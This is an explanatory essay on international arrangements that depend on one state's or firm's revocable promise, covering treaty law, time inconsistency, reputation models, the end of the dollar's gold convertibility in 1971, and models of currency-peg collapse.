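# International commitments that depend on one state's or one firm's promise

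## When an arrangement rests on one party's promise

Some international arrangements have many members but last only while one of them keeps a promise it could withdraw. Under the monetary system that governments agreed on in 1944, other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised foreign governments that it would exchange their dollars for gold at a set price, a right called convertibility. The United States ended the promise in 1971 without their consent. A recent example involves Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability so far reached. In 2023 it made a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell short of a stated standard. It dropped the promise in 2026.

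The *pledging party* is the state or firm whose promise the arrangement depends on. The *dependent parties* are those who have acted on the assumption that it will keep its promise, such as the central banks that held dollars, or any rival or regulator that planned around Anthropic's pause. Often the promise is a *unilateral commitment*, which one party makes on its own and can change without anyone else's consent. *Defection* means ending or breaking the promise, lawfully or not.

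Many agreements don't depend on one party's promise. If twenty countries with fleets of similar size agree to limit their catch from a shared fishing ground, each country's restraint matters about equally, and the agreement can probably survive the loss of one. But the difference is one of degree. If a single fleet takes half the catch, the other nineteen countries are in much the same position as the holders of dollars.

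### Promises, contracts and treaties

How firmly a promise binds depends partly on its legal form. In a contract, each side gives or promises something to the other, and a court can usually order a party that breaks the contract to pay for the damage. A treaty binds a state under international law. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 requires states to perform in good faith every treaty in force for them, and bars them from using their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A bare promise has neither kind of legal support, so a company that publishes a policy for its own conduct can normally change it later.

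States have a little less freedom than companies to go back on a promise. The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of lawyers, adopted ten guiding principles on states' unilateral declarations. Under these principles, a public declaration can create a legal obligation if the state shows that it means to be bound, the speaker has the authority to commit it, and the terms are clear and specific. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have this authority by virtue of their office. If the scope of the obligation is in doubt, the narrower interpretation applies.

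In April 1995 the permanent members of the UN Security Council made statements to the Conference on Disarmament, and states without nuclear weapons doubted that the statements bound anyone. The International Law Commission thought the wording supported their doubts. However, a statement can commit a state even if the state's own courts or laws reject it. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. The note was void under Colombian law because the minister had no power to make such a commitment, but when the Commission wrote, Colombia had not challenged the commitment internationally.

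Once a declaration binds a state, it may not revoke the declaration arbitrarily. Under the Commission's test, whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. Parties that depend on the declaration can therefore challenge a revocation on these grounds, although they may have no court to hear the challenge.

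Withdrawal means leaving an arrangement by a route its rules allow, while breach means failing to do what the rules still require. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state may withdraw from a treaty if the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally cannot withdraw without such consent unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. The distinction between withdrawal and breach affects who is at fault and what remedies the others have. It matters much less to whether the arrangement survives, because withdrawal gives the dependent parties some warning but they lose the same thing either way.

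### Why an honest promise can fail

Some promises are broken in bad faith, and others because of a shock that nobody could have planned for. But a promise can also fail without either, as the economists Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

Their simplest example is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it won't build dams or levees. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere, and there would be nothing to protect. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it.

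This is *time inconsistency*, in which a promise that is best to make today is no longer best to keep when the time comes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their economics prize, gives a starker example about tax. A government that needs revenue next year would like to promise a moderate tax on savings, since a heavy one would stop people saving. But by next year people have already saved, so taxing their savings discourages nobody, whereas taxing wages still discourages work. The government's best move is then to take all the income from savings before it raises any more from wages. Savers expect this and save nothing. The government then has to raise everything from wages, and everyone is worse off than if the government could have bound itself to its promise.

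The government's aims stay the same throughout. When it makes the plan, next year's tax rate affects both what happens next year and what people decide now in expectation of it. By the time it carries out the plan, people have already made those decisions, so a government choosing again has no reason to consider the rate's effect on them. Kydland and Prescott point out that this problem can arise even if the policymaker takes the entire future into account. It arises because nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect the decisions people are making today.

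Good intentions can even make matters worse. Suppose a central bank promises zero inflation, and workers and firms sign wage contracts on that basis. Unexpected inflation would then lower real wages and raise employment, so a central bank that dislikes unemployment is tempted to create it. Workers and firms anticipate this and set wages to match, so inflation rises and unemployment stays the same. In the model that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets out, a policymaker who cares more about unemployment ends up with higher inflation than one who cares less, and the same unemployment. The model makes the strong assumption that people forecast policy correctly, but Kydland and Prescott's wider argument requires only that people have some idea of how policy will respond to events.

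### When keeping a promise pays

A pledging party usually deals with the same dependent parties year after year, so if it breaks its promise, people stop trusting it. Economists treat this as a repeated game, and there is an exact condition for when the loss of trust is enough to deter the party from breaking its promise.

Let *B* be the yearly benefit of being trusted. Let *G* be the one-off gain from defecting, which is the amount by which the year of defection beats an ordinary year of keeping the promise. And let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the pledging party puts on next year compared with this year. If defection destroys trust for good, the pledging party loses *B* next year, *B* again the year after, and so on. Seen from today, those losses come to *dB* + *d*²*B* + *d*³*B* and so forth, which adds up to *B* × *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile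 as long as

*G* ≤ *B* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

*A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the derivation. If *d* is 0.9, then *d*/(1 − *d*) is 9, so a yearly benefit of 10 makes trust worth 90 today, and breaking the promise for a one-off gain of 60 is not worthwhile. If the yearly benefit falls to 5, trust is worth only 45, and breaking the promise for the same gain becomes worthwhile, even though the pledging party is no less honest than before.

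Impatience has a surprisingly large effect. If the yearly benefit stays at 10 and *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the value of trust drops from 90 to 40, which again makes 60 worth taking. Politics can lower *d* too. A government might weight next year at 0.9 but care only about years in which it holds office. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of surviving each year, its effective weight is 0.72, and trust is worth about 26 to it.

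The condition also assumes that trust never comes back. The economists Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, studied a milder case in which the public distrusts the central bank for one period and then forgives it. With the numbers above, one year of distrust means a loss of 10 × 0.9 = 9 in today's terms, which is far too little to deter a gain of 60. Distrust would have to last eleven years to do that. If a pledging party could repair its reputation at once, reputation would deter nothing.

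In Barro and Gordon's model, a promise of zero inflation always fails because the gain from cheating is as large as the loss that follows, and the loss counts for less because it comes a period later. A promise of low inflation can hold. With an average *d* of 0.9, the lowest rate that the central bank can credibly promise is about 5% of the rate it would choose with no promise; with 0.5, it's a third. A pledging party may be able to keep a modest promise where it would break an ideal one. Barro and Gordon also look at promises that vary with circumstances, which are related to the *escape clause*, a term that lets a party suspend or change its promise in stated circumstances. With such a promise, the central bank accepts some pain in ordinary times to build up credibility that it can draw on in a war or other emergency.

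Two further assumptions are easy to overlook. Dependent parties have to notice defection reasonably fast, a point that Jackson and colleagues list among the key ingredients, since a party that can cheat unseen for several years collects its gain several times before the losses start. And nobody can know in advance which year will be the last. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games*, a chapter of course notes, works through what happens otherwise. In the final year there is no future trust to lose, so the promise fails then. Everyone knows this, so good conduct in the year before earns nothing either, and the reasoning runs all the way back to the first year. (This holds when a single round, played on its own, has only one equilibrium. With more than one, the players can reward or punish each other even in the last round.)

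No one can look up the values of *B*, *G* and *d* for a real government or company, so the condition is mostly useful for working out which changes put a promise at risk and how their effects add up.

### Three routes to collapse

An arrangement that rests on one party's promise can collapse because that party can no longer keep its promise, because it no longer wants to, or because others stop believing that it will.

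The condition does not cover a party that is unable to keep its promise. A government that promises to exchange its paper currency for gold will default if claims grow far beyond its gold stock and enough holders present them, however much it values its reputation.

A party may become unwilling to keep its promise because the gain from defecting rises, the benefit of being trusted shrinks, or it comes to care less about later years. War can have more than one of these effects at once. In Barro and Gordon's account, it raises the value of surprise inflation and reduces the weight policymakers give to the future. A new government or board may also inherit the promise without sharing the aims behind it. Problems can start before the new leaders act because, as Kydland and Prescott observe, a change of administration immediately alters expectations of future policy.

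Disbelief can break a promise that the pledging party was able and willing to keep, because the yearly benefit of being trusted lasts only while people trust. In the earlier example, trust was worth 90, so a gain of 60 from defecting didn't tempt the pledging party. If half the dependent parties lose confidence and make other plans, the yearly benefit drops to 5 and trust is worth only 45, less than the gain from defecting. The doubters then turn out to be right, though the promise would have held if they had stayed. Doubt works faster when people can cash in the promise. A *run* is a rush to claim on a promise before others do, and economists have modelled runs on banks and on currency *pegs*, which are promises by a government or central bank to hold its currency at, or on one side of, a stated exchange rate.

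In real cases it can be hard to tell whether a promise failed because people stopped believing it, because the party couldn't keep it, or because the party chose not to. When people doubt a promise and start a run, they drain the reserves needed to keep it. And a government that says it can't pay may just be unwilling to spend that much.

### Making a promise costly to break

If a promise fails when a party gains by breaking it, an obvious response is to increase the penalty for breaking it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders try to make their threats and commitments believable. A leader *ties hands* by creating a penalty that applies only if he or she later fails to follow through. The standard case is a public pledge that voters will punish the leader for breaking, and this punishment is called an audience cost.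 A leader *sinks costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops.

In the weak case, trust is worth 45 and defection yields 60. If a public pledge adds a penalty of 20 for defecting, defection yields only 40 and the promise holds. If the pledging party instead spends 20 in advance, the money is gone whether or not it keeps the promise, and next year it still compares 60 with 45. Spending in advance can only inform the dependent parties about the pledging party's intentions, since a party that planned to defect would be less willing to spend the money. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars of international relations had often confused.

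The measures states actually take tend to both sink costs and tie their hands. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) notes that mobilization costs money whatever happens and also improves the odds of winning a war, which changes what the state will want to do later. Some states bluff in his model, unlike in models where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands, so an expensive gesture doesn't prove sincerity. Governments can also tie their hands by giving the decision to somebody else, as with independent central banks.

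Researchers disagree about whether audience costs are large enough to matter. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fits a model to monthly records of military disputes from 1993 to 2007 and finds that these costs tie leaders' hands in 78% of directed pairs of countries (A facing B counts separately from B facing A). That figure is inferred from how states behaved, not from direct observation of voters punishing leaders. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) argues that domestic audience costs arise only rarely, and mostly where the public already favoured a hard line and had pushed the leader into making the threat. In such cases it's difficult to tell whether voters object to the broken word or to the softer policy. Both works deal with military threats, which the public is at least likely to hear about. A promise about a gold price or a company's safety standard has a smaller audience,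 and those who can punish a breach are more likely to be creditors, customers or staff than voters.

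## The dollar's convertibility into gold, 1944 to 1971

In July 1944 the Allied governments met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to settle how their currencies would relate after the war. They wanted to prevent a repeat of the 1930s, when many countries had devalued to win exports from their neighbours and had put up trade barriers. *The Operation and Demise of the Bretton Woods System; 1958 to 1971* (Bordo, 2017) describes their agreement as a compromise between the fixed exchange rates of the old gold standard and the flexibility of the 1930s. The delegates also founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which would lend to members that ran short of foreign currency and have a say over changes in exchange rates.

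### How the system worked

Every member of the International Monetary Fund declared a par value, an official price for its currency. The United States set the dollar's par value at $35 per ounce of gold. Formally, all currencies had equal standing, but only the United States tied its own to gold. The other members tied theirs to the dollar and maintained the exchange rate by buying and selling dollars.

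Suppose West German exporters earned more dollars than German importers needed. When the exporters sold the surplus for marks, the mark tended to rise above its par value. The Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, could stop the rise by buying the dollars with newly created marks. It could then keep the dollars in the United States and earn interest, or exchange them at the US Treasury for gold at $35 an ounce. Only foreign governments and central banks could make this exchange, and private speculators could not buy gold in the United States.

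When a country like Britain paid out more abroad than it received, it lost reserves and had to choose between austerity at home and devaluation. The United States could instead cover a deficit in its own currency for as long as other countries were willing to hold the dollars. German officials complained that American deficits exported inflation to them. The French resented the profit the United States made by issuing money that everyone else had to hold.

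The system took almost fifteen years to become fully operational, because Europe had hardly any gold or dollars after the war. Eight European countries did not make their currencies convertible for trade and other current payments until December 1958, so the full system ran for about twelve years. In those years, according to Bordo, economic growth was higher and steadier than in any other period of the past century and a half except 1983 to 2006. The dependent parties therefore had good reason to want the system to last.

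### What the United States was bound to do

The promise to sell gold was not quite a treaty obligation. Article IV of the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945) required each member to keep exchange rates for immediate transactions in its territory within 1% of par. A member counted as meeting this requirement if its authorities "in fact freely buy and sell gold" at close to the par price to settle international payments. A member that stopped selling gold did not break Article IV by doing so, but it then had to keep its exchange rates within the 1% limit by other means.

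Article VIII came closer to a duty to redeem dollars. It required the United States to buy back dollars that another member had recently earned through trade or other current transactions, or needed to convert for such payments. The United States could choose to pay in gold or in the other member's currency, so the Bank of France might present dollars and receive francs. A central bank that had built up dollars over many years and simply preferred gold generally had no claim under this Article.

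The Articles protected the price of gold more firmly. A member could change its par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term nobody defined, and it had to consult the IMF first. Once the total change passed 10%, the IMF could object, and a member that went ahead anyway could lose access to IMF loans. This penalty was weak. France broke the rules in 1948 and lost access until 1952, but it was receiving Marshall Plan aid, so the loss had little effect. Britain gave the IMF one day's notice of its devaluation in 1949. Canada let its currency float in 1950 and did not return to the par value system until 1961.

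American law also left the United States free to stop selling gold. According to a memorandum dated 27 June by staff at the Federal Reserve (1947), every purchase by a foreign authority needed specific authorization from the Secretary of the Treasury, and the buyer had to explain what the gold was for. The staff thought that this kept reminding foreigners that the United States "could at any time discontinue sales of gold". They proposed a blanket authorization, mainly for its psychological effect, and pointed out that the government could still end it at any time. The proposal seemed to carry little risk in 1947, when the United States had three times as much gold as in 1934 and was earning far more abroad than it spent.

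According to the same memorandum, Congress had reserved the power to change the dollar's par value, so a president needed its vote to devalue the dollar against gold. The staff did find some loopholes, such as that the Treasury could apparently sell gold to private traders abroad at more than $35 an ounce. But the president could stop gold sales altogether through the Treasury, without a vote in Congress. The convertibility that supported every other country's exchange rate was therefore a unilateral commitment, even though it was part of a multilateral treaty.

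### Triffin's dilemma

In 1960 the economist Robert Triffin argued that the arrangement would undermine itself. As world trade grows, central banks need larger reserves to defend their exchange rates. Gold mines could not supply them, because the par values set in the 1940s had left gold too cheap and the main producers, South Africa and the Soviet Union, were unreliable. Central banks therefore had to build up dollars, which they could do only if the United States kept paying out more than it took in. But each extra dollar abroad was another claim on an American gold stock that was not growing. Eventually the claims would exceed the gold, and each holder would have a reason to convert before the others did.

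The United States could avoid this by ending its deficit, but that would stop the supply of new reserves, and Triffin feared a worldwide deflation like that of the 1930s. So the United States couldn't supply the world with reserves indefinitely and still keep its promise believable.

Foreign central banks' dollar holdings can outgrow the US gold stock without anyone behaving badly. Suppose the gold is initially worth twice as much as those holdings and its value stays constant. If the holdings grow by 7% a year, they overtake the gold in the eleventh year. At 4%, they overtake it in the eighteenth.

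The figures moved in the direction Triffin described. The table draws on Bordo for the early years, and on the economist Machlup's *The Book Value of Monetary Gold* and Aliber's *Auric Goldfinger, Henry Morgenthau, and Camp David* (2021) for the later ones.

| Date | US gold stock | Dollar claims held abroad | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the Second World War | Two-thirds of the world's monetary gold | Few; most countries were short of dollars | Bordo |
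| 1959 | Equal to all dollar claims abroad, private and official | Equal to the gold stock | Bordo |
| 1964 | Less than official claims alone | Official claims exceed the gold stock | Bordo |
| December 1967 | | Official currency reserves of $27.6 billion, chiefly dollars | Machlup |
| Mid-1971 | Falling towards $10 billion | Official currency reserves of $53.2 billion, chiefly dollars | Machlup; Aliber |

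The reserve figures include some currencies other than the dollar, so they slightly overstate the claims on American gold, but by the summer of 1971 foreign authorities held roughly five dollars for every dollar's worth of gold in the United States. The crossing in 1964 matters more than the one in 1959 because only official holders could ask for gold. From 1964 on, the United States could not have paid every government entitled to ask.

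### Holding the price at $35

The first alarm came in October 1960, when the price of gold on the private market in London jumped to $40.50 an ounce. Traders feared that John F. Kennedy would win the presidency and pursue inflationary policies. The high price was dangerous because central banks could see that their dollars were worth less gold than the United States claimed, and they could in principle buy gold from the Treasury at $35 and resell it at a profit.

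In 1961 eight central banks, including the Federal Reserve, set up the Gold Pool. They combined some of their gold and sold it in London when necessary to keep the price near $35 an ounce. Some of the parties that depended on the American promise were now using their own gold to protect it.

The United States also gave foreign central banks reasons to hold on to their dollars. The Treasury sold them bonds denominated in their own currencies, so that they would not lose if the dollar fell. The Federal Reserve set up swap lines, under which it and a foreign central bank exchanged currencies and agreed to reverse the exchange later, typically at the same rate. This temporarily protected the foreign bank against devaluation and gave it less need to ask for gold. The swap lines grew from $900 million in March 1962 to $11.2 billion in August 1971. In 1963 the United States began taxing outflows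 of capital. American officials also used threats, telling West Germany that they might withdraw American troops if it converted its dollars into gold.

Bordo judges that these measures protected the gold stock until the mid-1960s. Then gold production levelled off, private demand rose, and from 1966 the Pool was selling more than it bought. American officials had regarded sterling, the other main reserve currency, as a first line of defence for the dollar. After Britain devalued the pound in November 1967, speculators turned to gold. Between December 1967 and March 1968 the Pool lost $3 billion in gold, of which the United States bore $2.2 billion.

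On 17 March 1968 the members closed the Pool and split the gold market in two. Central banks would continue to trade gold with each other at $35 an ounce, but they would not trade on the private market, where supply and demand would set the price. This stopped private buyers from draining official gold, but it didn't reduce the claims that governments held, so over the next three years the United States pressed other governments not to convert their dollars into gold.

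The pressure seems to have worked. By Machlup's figures, other countries' currency reserves almost doubled between the end of 1967 and June 1971, while their gold holdings fell slightly, from $27.4 billion to $26.0 billion. He concludes that they knew they could buy only negligible amounts of American gold, and that the dollar was no longer really convertible. On that view, the United States in effect gave up its promise in March 1968, and formally ending it in 1971 was mostly symbolic. But the right to convert still had some value as a threat, as became clear when governments began to use it.

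### The weekend at Camp David

The American payments deficit was $9 billion in 1970 and had reached $30 billion by August 1971. Foreign central banks had to buy most of those dollars with newly created money of their own. On 5 May 1971 the Bundesbank stopped buying dollars and let the mark float, with the market setting its exchange rate. Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland took similar steps. On 7 May Treasury Secretary John Connally said in a press statement that the United States contemplated no change in its gold policy (U.S. Treasury, 1971).

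In early August, France and Britain indicated that they intended to convert dollars into gold. On 12 August Connally telephoned H. R. Haldeman, President Nixon's chief of staff, who recorded the call in his diary (Nixon Library, *August 12, 1971*). Connally said the gold market had had two bad days and he expected a worse one to follow. There was no panic yet, he said, but "we're losing the initiative". He met Nixon that afternoon, and they decided to take a small group to Camp David, the president's retreat in Maryland, and make an announcement after the weekend.

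The first meeting ran from 3:15 to 7:00 on Friday 13 August. The *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection* (Haldeman, 1971) lists the officials present as Connally and his under-secretary Paul Volcker, Arthur Burns of the Federal Reserve, and several of Nixon's economic advisers and White House staff. No foreign official attended, nor did anyone from the IMF or the State Department. According to a book review in The Foreign Service Journal (2022), Connally and Nixon had agreed the day before on policies that Volcker had been developing for two years.

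On the morning of Saturday, August 14, 1971, Nixon was still deciding whether to close the "gold window", as officials called the Treasury's gold sales. At 4:30 he woke Haldeman to talk about his speech and mentioned that Burns had raised a problem with closing it. By 8:40 he was, in Haldeman's words, "almost around to Connally's view". Haldeman's entry in the Nixon Library's *August 14, 1971* records that Nixon later sent everyone out except his four main economic officials. He had decided by then, and the discussion was meant to win Burns over. Secretary of State William Rogers was to get a telephone call saying that strong action was coming.

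Nixon gave instructions not to brief any members of Congress in advance, according to Haldeman's entry in the Nixon Library's *August 15, 1971*. He didn't need their votes because he was stopping gold sales and leaving the dollar's par value unchanged. That Sunday evening, he announced on television that the United States would suspend the dollar's convertibility into gold, freeze wages and prices, and impose a 10% surcharge on imports. He described the suspension as temporary, but the United States never lifted it.

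The date of the decision is uncertain. Nixon told Haldeman on the Saturday that work had begun in March and that "we made the decision three months ago". If so, officials were already preparing the move when Connally told the press on 7 May that no change was planned. But Nixon was thinking about how the story would look. The White House planned to tell reporters that he had decided 60 days earlier, and on the Sunday he talked about building "a mythology" around the programme. Most likely, he and Connally had settled on a broad package by early summer and left the gold question open until that weekend.

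*When America Remade the World Economy*, a Project Syndicate essay for the anniversary, argues that the United States had little alternative to ending convertibility. It couldn't have paid all its official creditors, but it still had about $10 billion in gold and could have paid some of them. It might also have raised interest rates to attract dollars back, though that would have increased unemployment. Nixon remarked on the Saturday that he was only doing in August what he would have done in January anyway. This suggests that France and Britain affected the date more than the outcome, and that the United States became unwilling to accept the consequences of keeping its promise before it became unable to keep it.

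### What other states could do in reply

When the United States stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold in 1971, those governments and the IMF could do very little about it. Under Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement, the United States could offer the governments their own currencies instead. The IMF's usual penalty was to stop lending to a member, which had not worked even against France in 1948.

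Once the United States stopped converting dollars into gold, the dollar's value depended on the foreign exchange market. A central bank could keep buying dollars at the old rate, which meant creating more of its own money and risking inflation, or it could stop buying and let its currency rise. A rise would hurt its exporters and reduce the value, in its own currency, of the dollars it already held. The central banks that had done the most since 1968 to hold dollars instead of converting them into gold stood to lose the most.

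The United States used the import surcharge to push them towards the second course. The surcharge would stay in place while governments negotiated a new gold price and new exchange rates, which gave each exporting country a reason to settle. The other countries might have resisted if they had acted together, but someone in a White House discussion a week later observed that those countries could not agree on what they wanted (Haldeman, *August 21, 1971*, Nixon Library). Opinion abroad was divided too. The Spectator (1971), a British magazine, agreed that Washington had in effect imposed a dollar standard on the world, but did not want to put the IMF's rules before people's livelihoods.

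The United States had a good deal to gain from breaking its promise to convert dollars into gold. Its creditors had few ways to punish it for doing so, because they still needed the dollar for trade and several of them relied on American troops.

In December 1971 the main industrial countries met at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington and agreed on new fixed exchange rates, with more room for movement around each one. The new rates were not backed by gold sales, and governments soon disagreed about who should defend them. Britain let the pound float in June 1972. In August the price of gold on the private market reached $70 an ounce, and a White House adviser, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *International Monetary Policy, 1969–1972*, worried that Europeans thought the United States was leaving them to bear "the sole burden" of defending the rates. By September the United States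 was willing to help, but held that the main responsibility lay with the countries whose currencies were under pressure to rise.

By March 1973 the major currencies were floating. Truman (2017), in *The End of the Bretton Woods International Monetary System*, says that the efforts to modify the system before August 1971 and the efforts to reform it afterwards both failed in the short run. Floating violated the IMF's rules until members amended them later in the 1970s, a change that IMF lawyers have called "a complete departure from the par value system".

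### Design or inflation

Triffin's followers blame the system's design, arguing that a promise to redeem a growing stock of dollars with a fixed stock of gold was bound to fail, whoever was in charge. Bordo considers American inflation the main cause. The Federal Reserve kept inflation low until 1965 and then let it rise, partly to help the Treasury finance the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes, and partly because policymakers believed that some inflation would reduce unemployment. Higher American inflation led to larger deficits, which spread the inflation abroad. Bordo also faults the link between gold and the dollar, the difficulty of changing exchange rates, and the surplus countries' reluctance to revalue, so he and Triffin's followers disagree about how much each cause mattered.

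The timing partly supports Bordo. Official claims exceeded the gold stock in 1964, but the system worked reasonably well until 1967, and the Gold Pool collapsed only after more than two years of rising American inflation. But the United States already needed the Pool, the swap lines and the tax on capital outflows before 1965, while inflation was still low. The jump in the gold price in 1960 fits either account. Traders feared inflation that hadn't happened yet, but their fear may have had more effect because the gold stock barely covered the claims.

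The way the system failed is stronger evidence against Triffin. He was right that holders of dollars would eventually ask for gold, but he expected the United States to protect its gold by tightening monetary policy, and the world to sink into deflation as a result. The United States loosened policy instead. German money growth rose from 6.8% to 12% in 1971, and German inflation rose from 1.8% in 1969 to 5.3% in 1971. When the Bundesbank stopped buying dollars in May 1971, its pressing problem was inflation, not a shortage of American gold.

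The economists Despres, Kindleberger and Salant argued in 1966 that the deficit was not a problem. They compared the United States to a bank. Europeans borrowed from it for long periods because its capital markets were deeper and cheaper, and they kept short-term deposits there because they wanted safe and useful assets. No bank holds enough cash to pay all its depositors at once, yet most banks survive. On this view, the system could have continued indefinitely.

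The dollar's later history partly supports the view that inflation was important. Central banks went on holding dollars after 1971 with no right to exchange them for gold. They moved away from the dollar when American inflation was high in the 1970s, and speculators attacked it in 1978. It recovered after Volcker, by then chairman of the Federal Reserve, brought inflation down in the 1980s. This is probably the best evidence for the importance of inflation, because there was no gold promise throughout those years. But it only concerns whether people will hold dollars, and doesn't show that the United States could have kept selling gold at $35 an ounce.

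Triffin has the better of the argument on that narrower point. In 1947 Federal Reserve staff were already listing reasons why people doubted the gold price. American prices had risen substantially, with gold the only exception, and many observers thought that the world had too little monetary gold at $35 an ounce. South American officials told visitors from the Federal Reserve that they would rather borrow against their gold than sell it, because they weren't sure they could buy it back. The inflation that Bordo blames came eighteen years later. It made $35 look cheaper each year, but it can't have caused a shortage that people saw in 1947.

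The arrangement would probably have lasted longer if the United States had kept its prices stable after 1965. Speculators would have had less reason to attack the Gold Pool, Germany would have had less inflation to keep out, and there might have been no crisis in August 1971. But foreign dollar holdings would still have grown with world trade, as in the example where they overtook the gold more slowly.

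There were two ways to deal with that growth, and both had drawbacks. The United States could have doubled the price of gold, as some economists urged, which would have doubled the dollar value of its gold stock and encouraged mining. Critics objected that this was time inconsistent, because central banks would then expect another rise and hold fewer dollars. The alternative was a new reserve asset that was not a claim on American gold. IMF members created one in 1969, the special drawing right, which the IMF credited to them in proportion to their contributions. Bordo considers it too little and too late. More discipline in Washington could have allowed it another ten years, in which it might have grown large enough to matter. But the United States would still not have had enough gold to pay every government entitled to ask for it, so its promise would still have depended on most of them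 not asking.

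## Three currency pegs: Argentina, Hong Kong and Switzerland

Only foreign governments could ask the United States for gold, and most of them had reasons not to ask. A central bank that pegs its currency has less protection, because almost anyone who holds the currency can sell it at the official rate, and the bank must then pay out foreign money. In the late 1970s the economist Paul Krugman worked out how such a peg ends. *The Logic of Currency Crises* (Obstfeld, 1994) explains that Krugman borrowed the idea from research on governments that hold down the price of gold by selling from a stockpile.

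### Why the last reserves go all at once

In Krugman's 1979 model, from *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, a government spends more than it collects in tax, and its central bank creates money to cover the gap. People don't want to hold the extra money, so they exchange it for foreign currency and the bank's reserves fall. Krugman showed that a sudden attack takes all the remaining reserves and ends the peg earlier than this gradual decline would.

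Flood and Garber (1984) wrote the model in straight-line equations and solved it for the date of collapse. Flood and Kramer (1996), in *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994*, give the derivation. The money supply *M* is the sum of the bank's reserves and its domestic credit, meaning the money it has created by lending at home. Credit grows by a fixed amount *μ* each year. Let *s* be the price of foreign currency. People's demand for money is then

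*M* = *βs* − *α* × (yearly change in *s*),

where *β* sets how much money people hold when they expect a steady exchange rate, and *α* measures how far they cut their holdings when they expect the currency to fall. While the peg lasts, *s* doesn't change, so *M* doesn't either, and every unit of new credit costs the bank one unit of reserves. If the bank starts with reserves of *R*₀, the peg collapses after

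*T* = (*R*₀ − *αμ*/*β*)/*μ* years.

In an invented example, the peg is at 1.00, and the money supply of 200 consists of 100 in reserves and 100 in credit. Credit grows by 10 a year, so a steady drain would empty the reserves in ten years. *β* is 200 and *α* is 600. Once the peg is gone, the price of foreign currency will rise by 10/200, or 0.05, a year. People who foresee this want to hold 600 × 0.05 = 30 less money, and the only way they can all get rid of it is to exchange it at the central bank. The formula gives (100 − 30)/10 = 7 years. The bank still has reserves of 30 at that point, and it loses them all at once.

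In the model, the attack comes after exactly seven years because that is when foreign currency would cost 1.00, the pegged price, if speculators had already bought all the reserves. After six years it would cost only 0.95, so speculators who had paid 1.00 for it would lose money. After eight years it would cost 1.05, a certain profit of 5%. Nobody would wait until then, because somebody else could take the profit a moment earlier. Competition between speculators brings the attack forward to the moment when the profit is zero, without anyone panicking or making a mistake.

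Larger deficits shorten the peg's life more than one might guess. If credit grows by 20 a year instead of 10, the peg lasts two years, and the final rush takes 60 of reserves.

Real attacks are less orderly, partly because nobody can forecast the deficit so exactly. Obstfeld describes a later version in which credit grows unpredictably. Interest rates climb as reserves fall and the risk of collapse grows, and the currency drops abruptly when the peg collapses.

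### When expectations tip the outcome

Obstfeld's main objection was that the government in Krugman's model makes no decisions and just keeps creating money until its reserves run out. By the 1990s a rich country could borrow more reserves, raise interest rates or cut its spending, and each of these had some chance of saving the peg if the government was willing to accept the hardship it caused. So Obstfeld modelled a government that weighs the harm from defending the peg against the harm from abandoning it.

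In a simple case of his model, it devalues when

½*λ*(*w* + *u* + *y*)² > *c*.

Here *w* is the extra pay that workers negotiated because they expected a devaluation. This extra pay makes the country's exports more expensive. The size of an unexpected slump is *u*, and *y* is the amount by which the government would like output to exceed its normal level. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, reflects how willing the government is to accept inflation to reduce unemployment. The fixed penalty for breaking the promise, such as embarrassment and lost credibility, is *c*.

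Since *w* depends on what workers think the government will do, the same economy can have two different outcomes, each confirming the belief that led to it. In Obstfeld's numerical example, output shocks range evenly from a boom of 3% to a slump of 3%. If workers think the government is fairly tough, they ask for little, and the government devalues only in slumps worse than about 1%, which occur a third of the time. If they think it is weak, they ask for more, and firms lose business abroad. The government then devalues unless there is a boom of at least 2.3%, which means it devalues about nine times in ten.

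Interest rates can have the same effect. Lenders charge more when they expect a devaluation, and a government that has to borrow at those higher rates has more to gain from devaluing. Long-term debt gives some protection because less of it has to be refinanced during a scare. Borrowing in foreign currency also helps if it lets the government avoid its home bond market altogether, but in Obstfeld's model a small amount can make the bad outcome worse.

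His main example was Sweden in 1992. The year before, Sweden had unilaterally pegged the krona to a basket of European currencies, partly to show that it was ready to join the European Community. In September 1992 the central bank successfully defended the peg by raising its overnight lending rate to 500% a year. When speculators attacked again in November, the bank sold more than 160 billion kronor's worth of foreign currency in six days, raised interest rates only modestly, and let the krona float. Sweden could have borrowed more reserves, but unemployment had roughly doubled, its banks were in trouble, and Britain and Italy had already left the European exchange-rate system, so it had less to gain by proving it could stay pegged.

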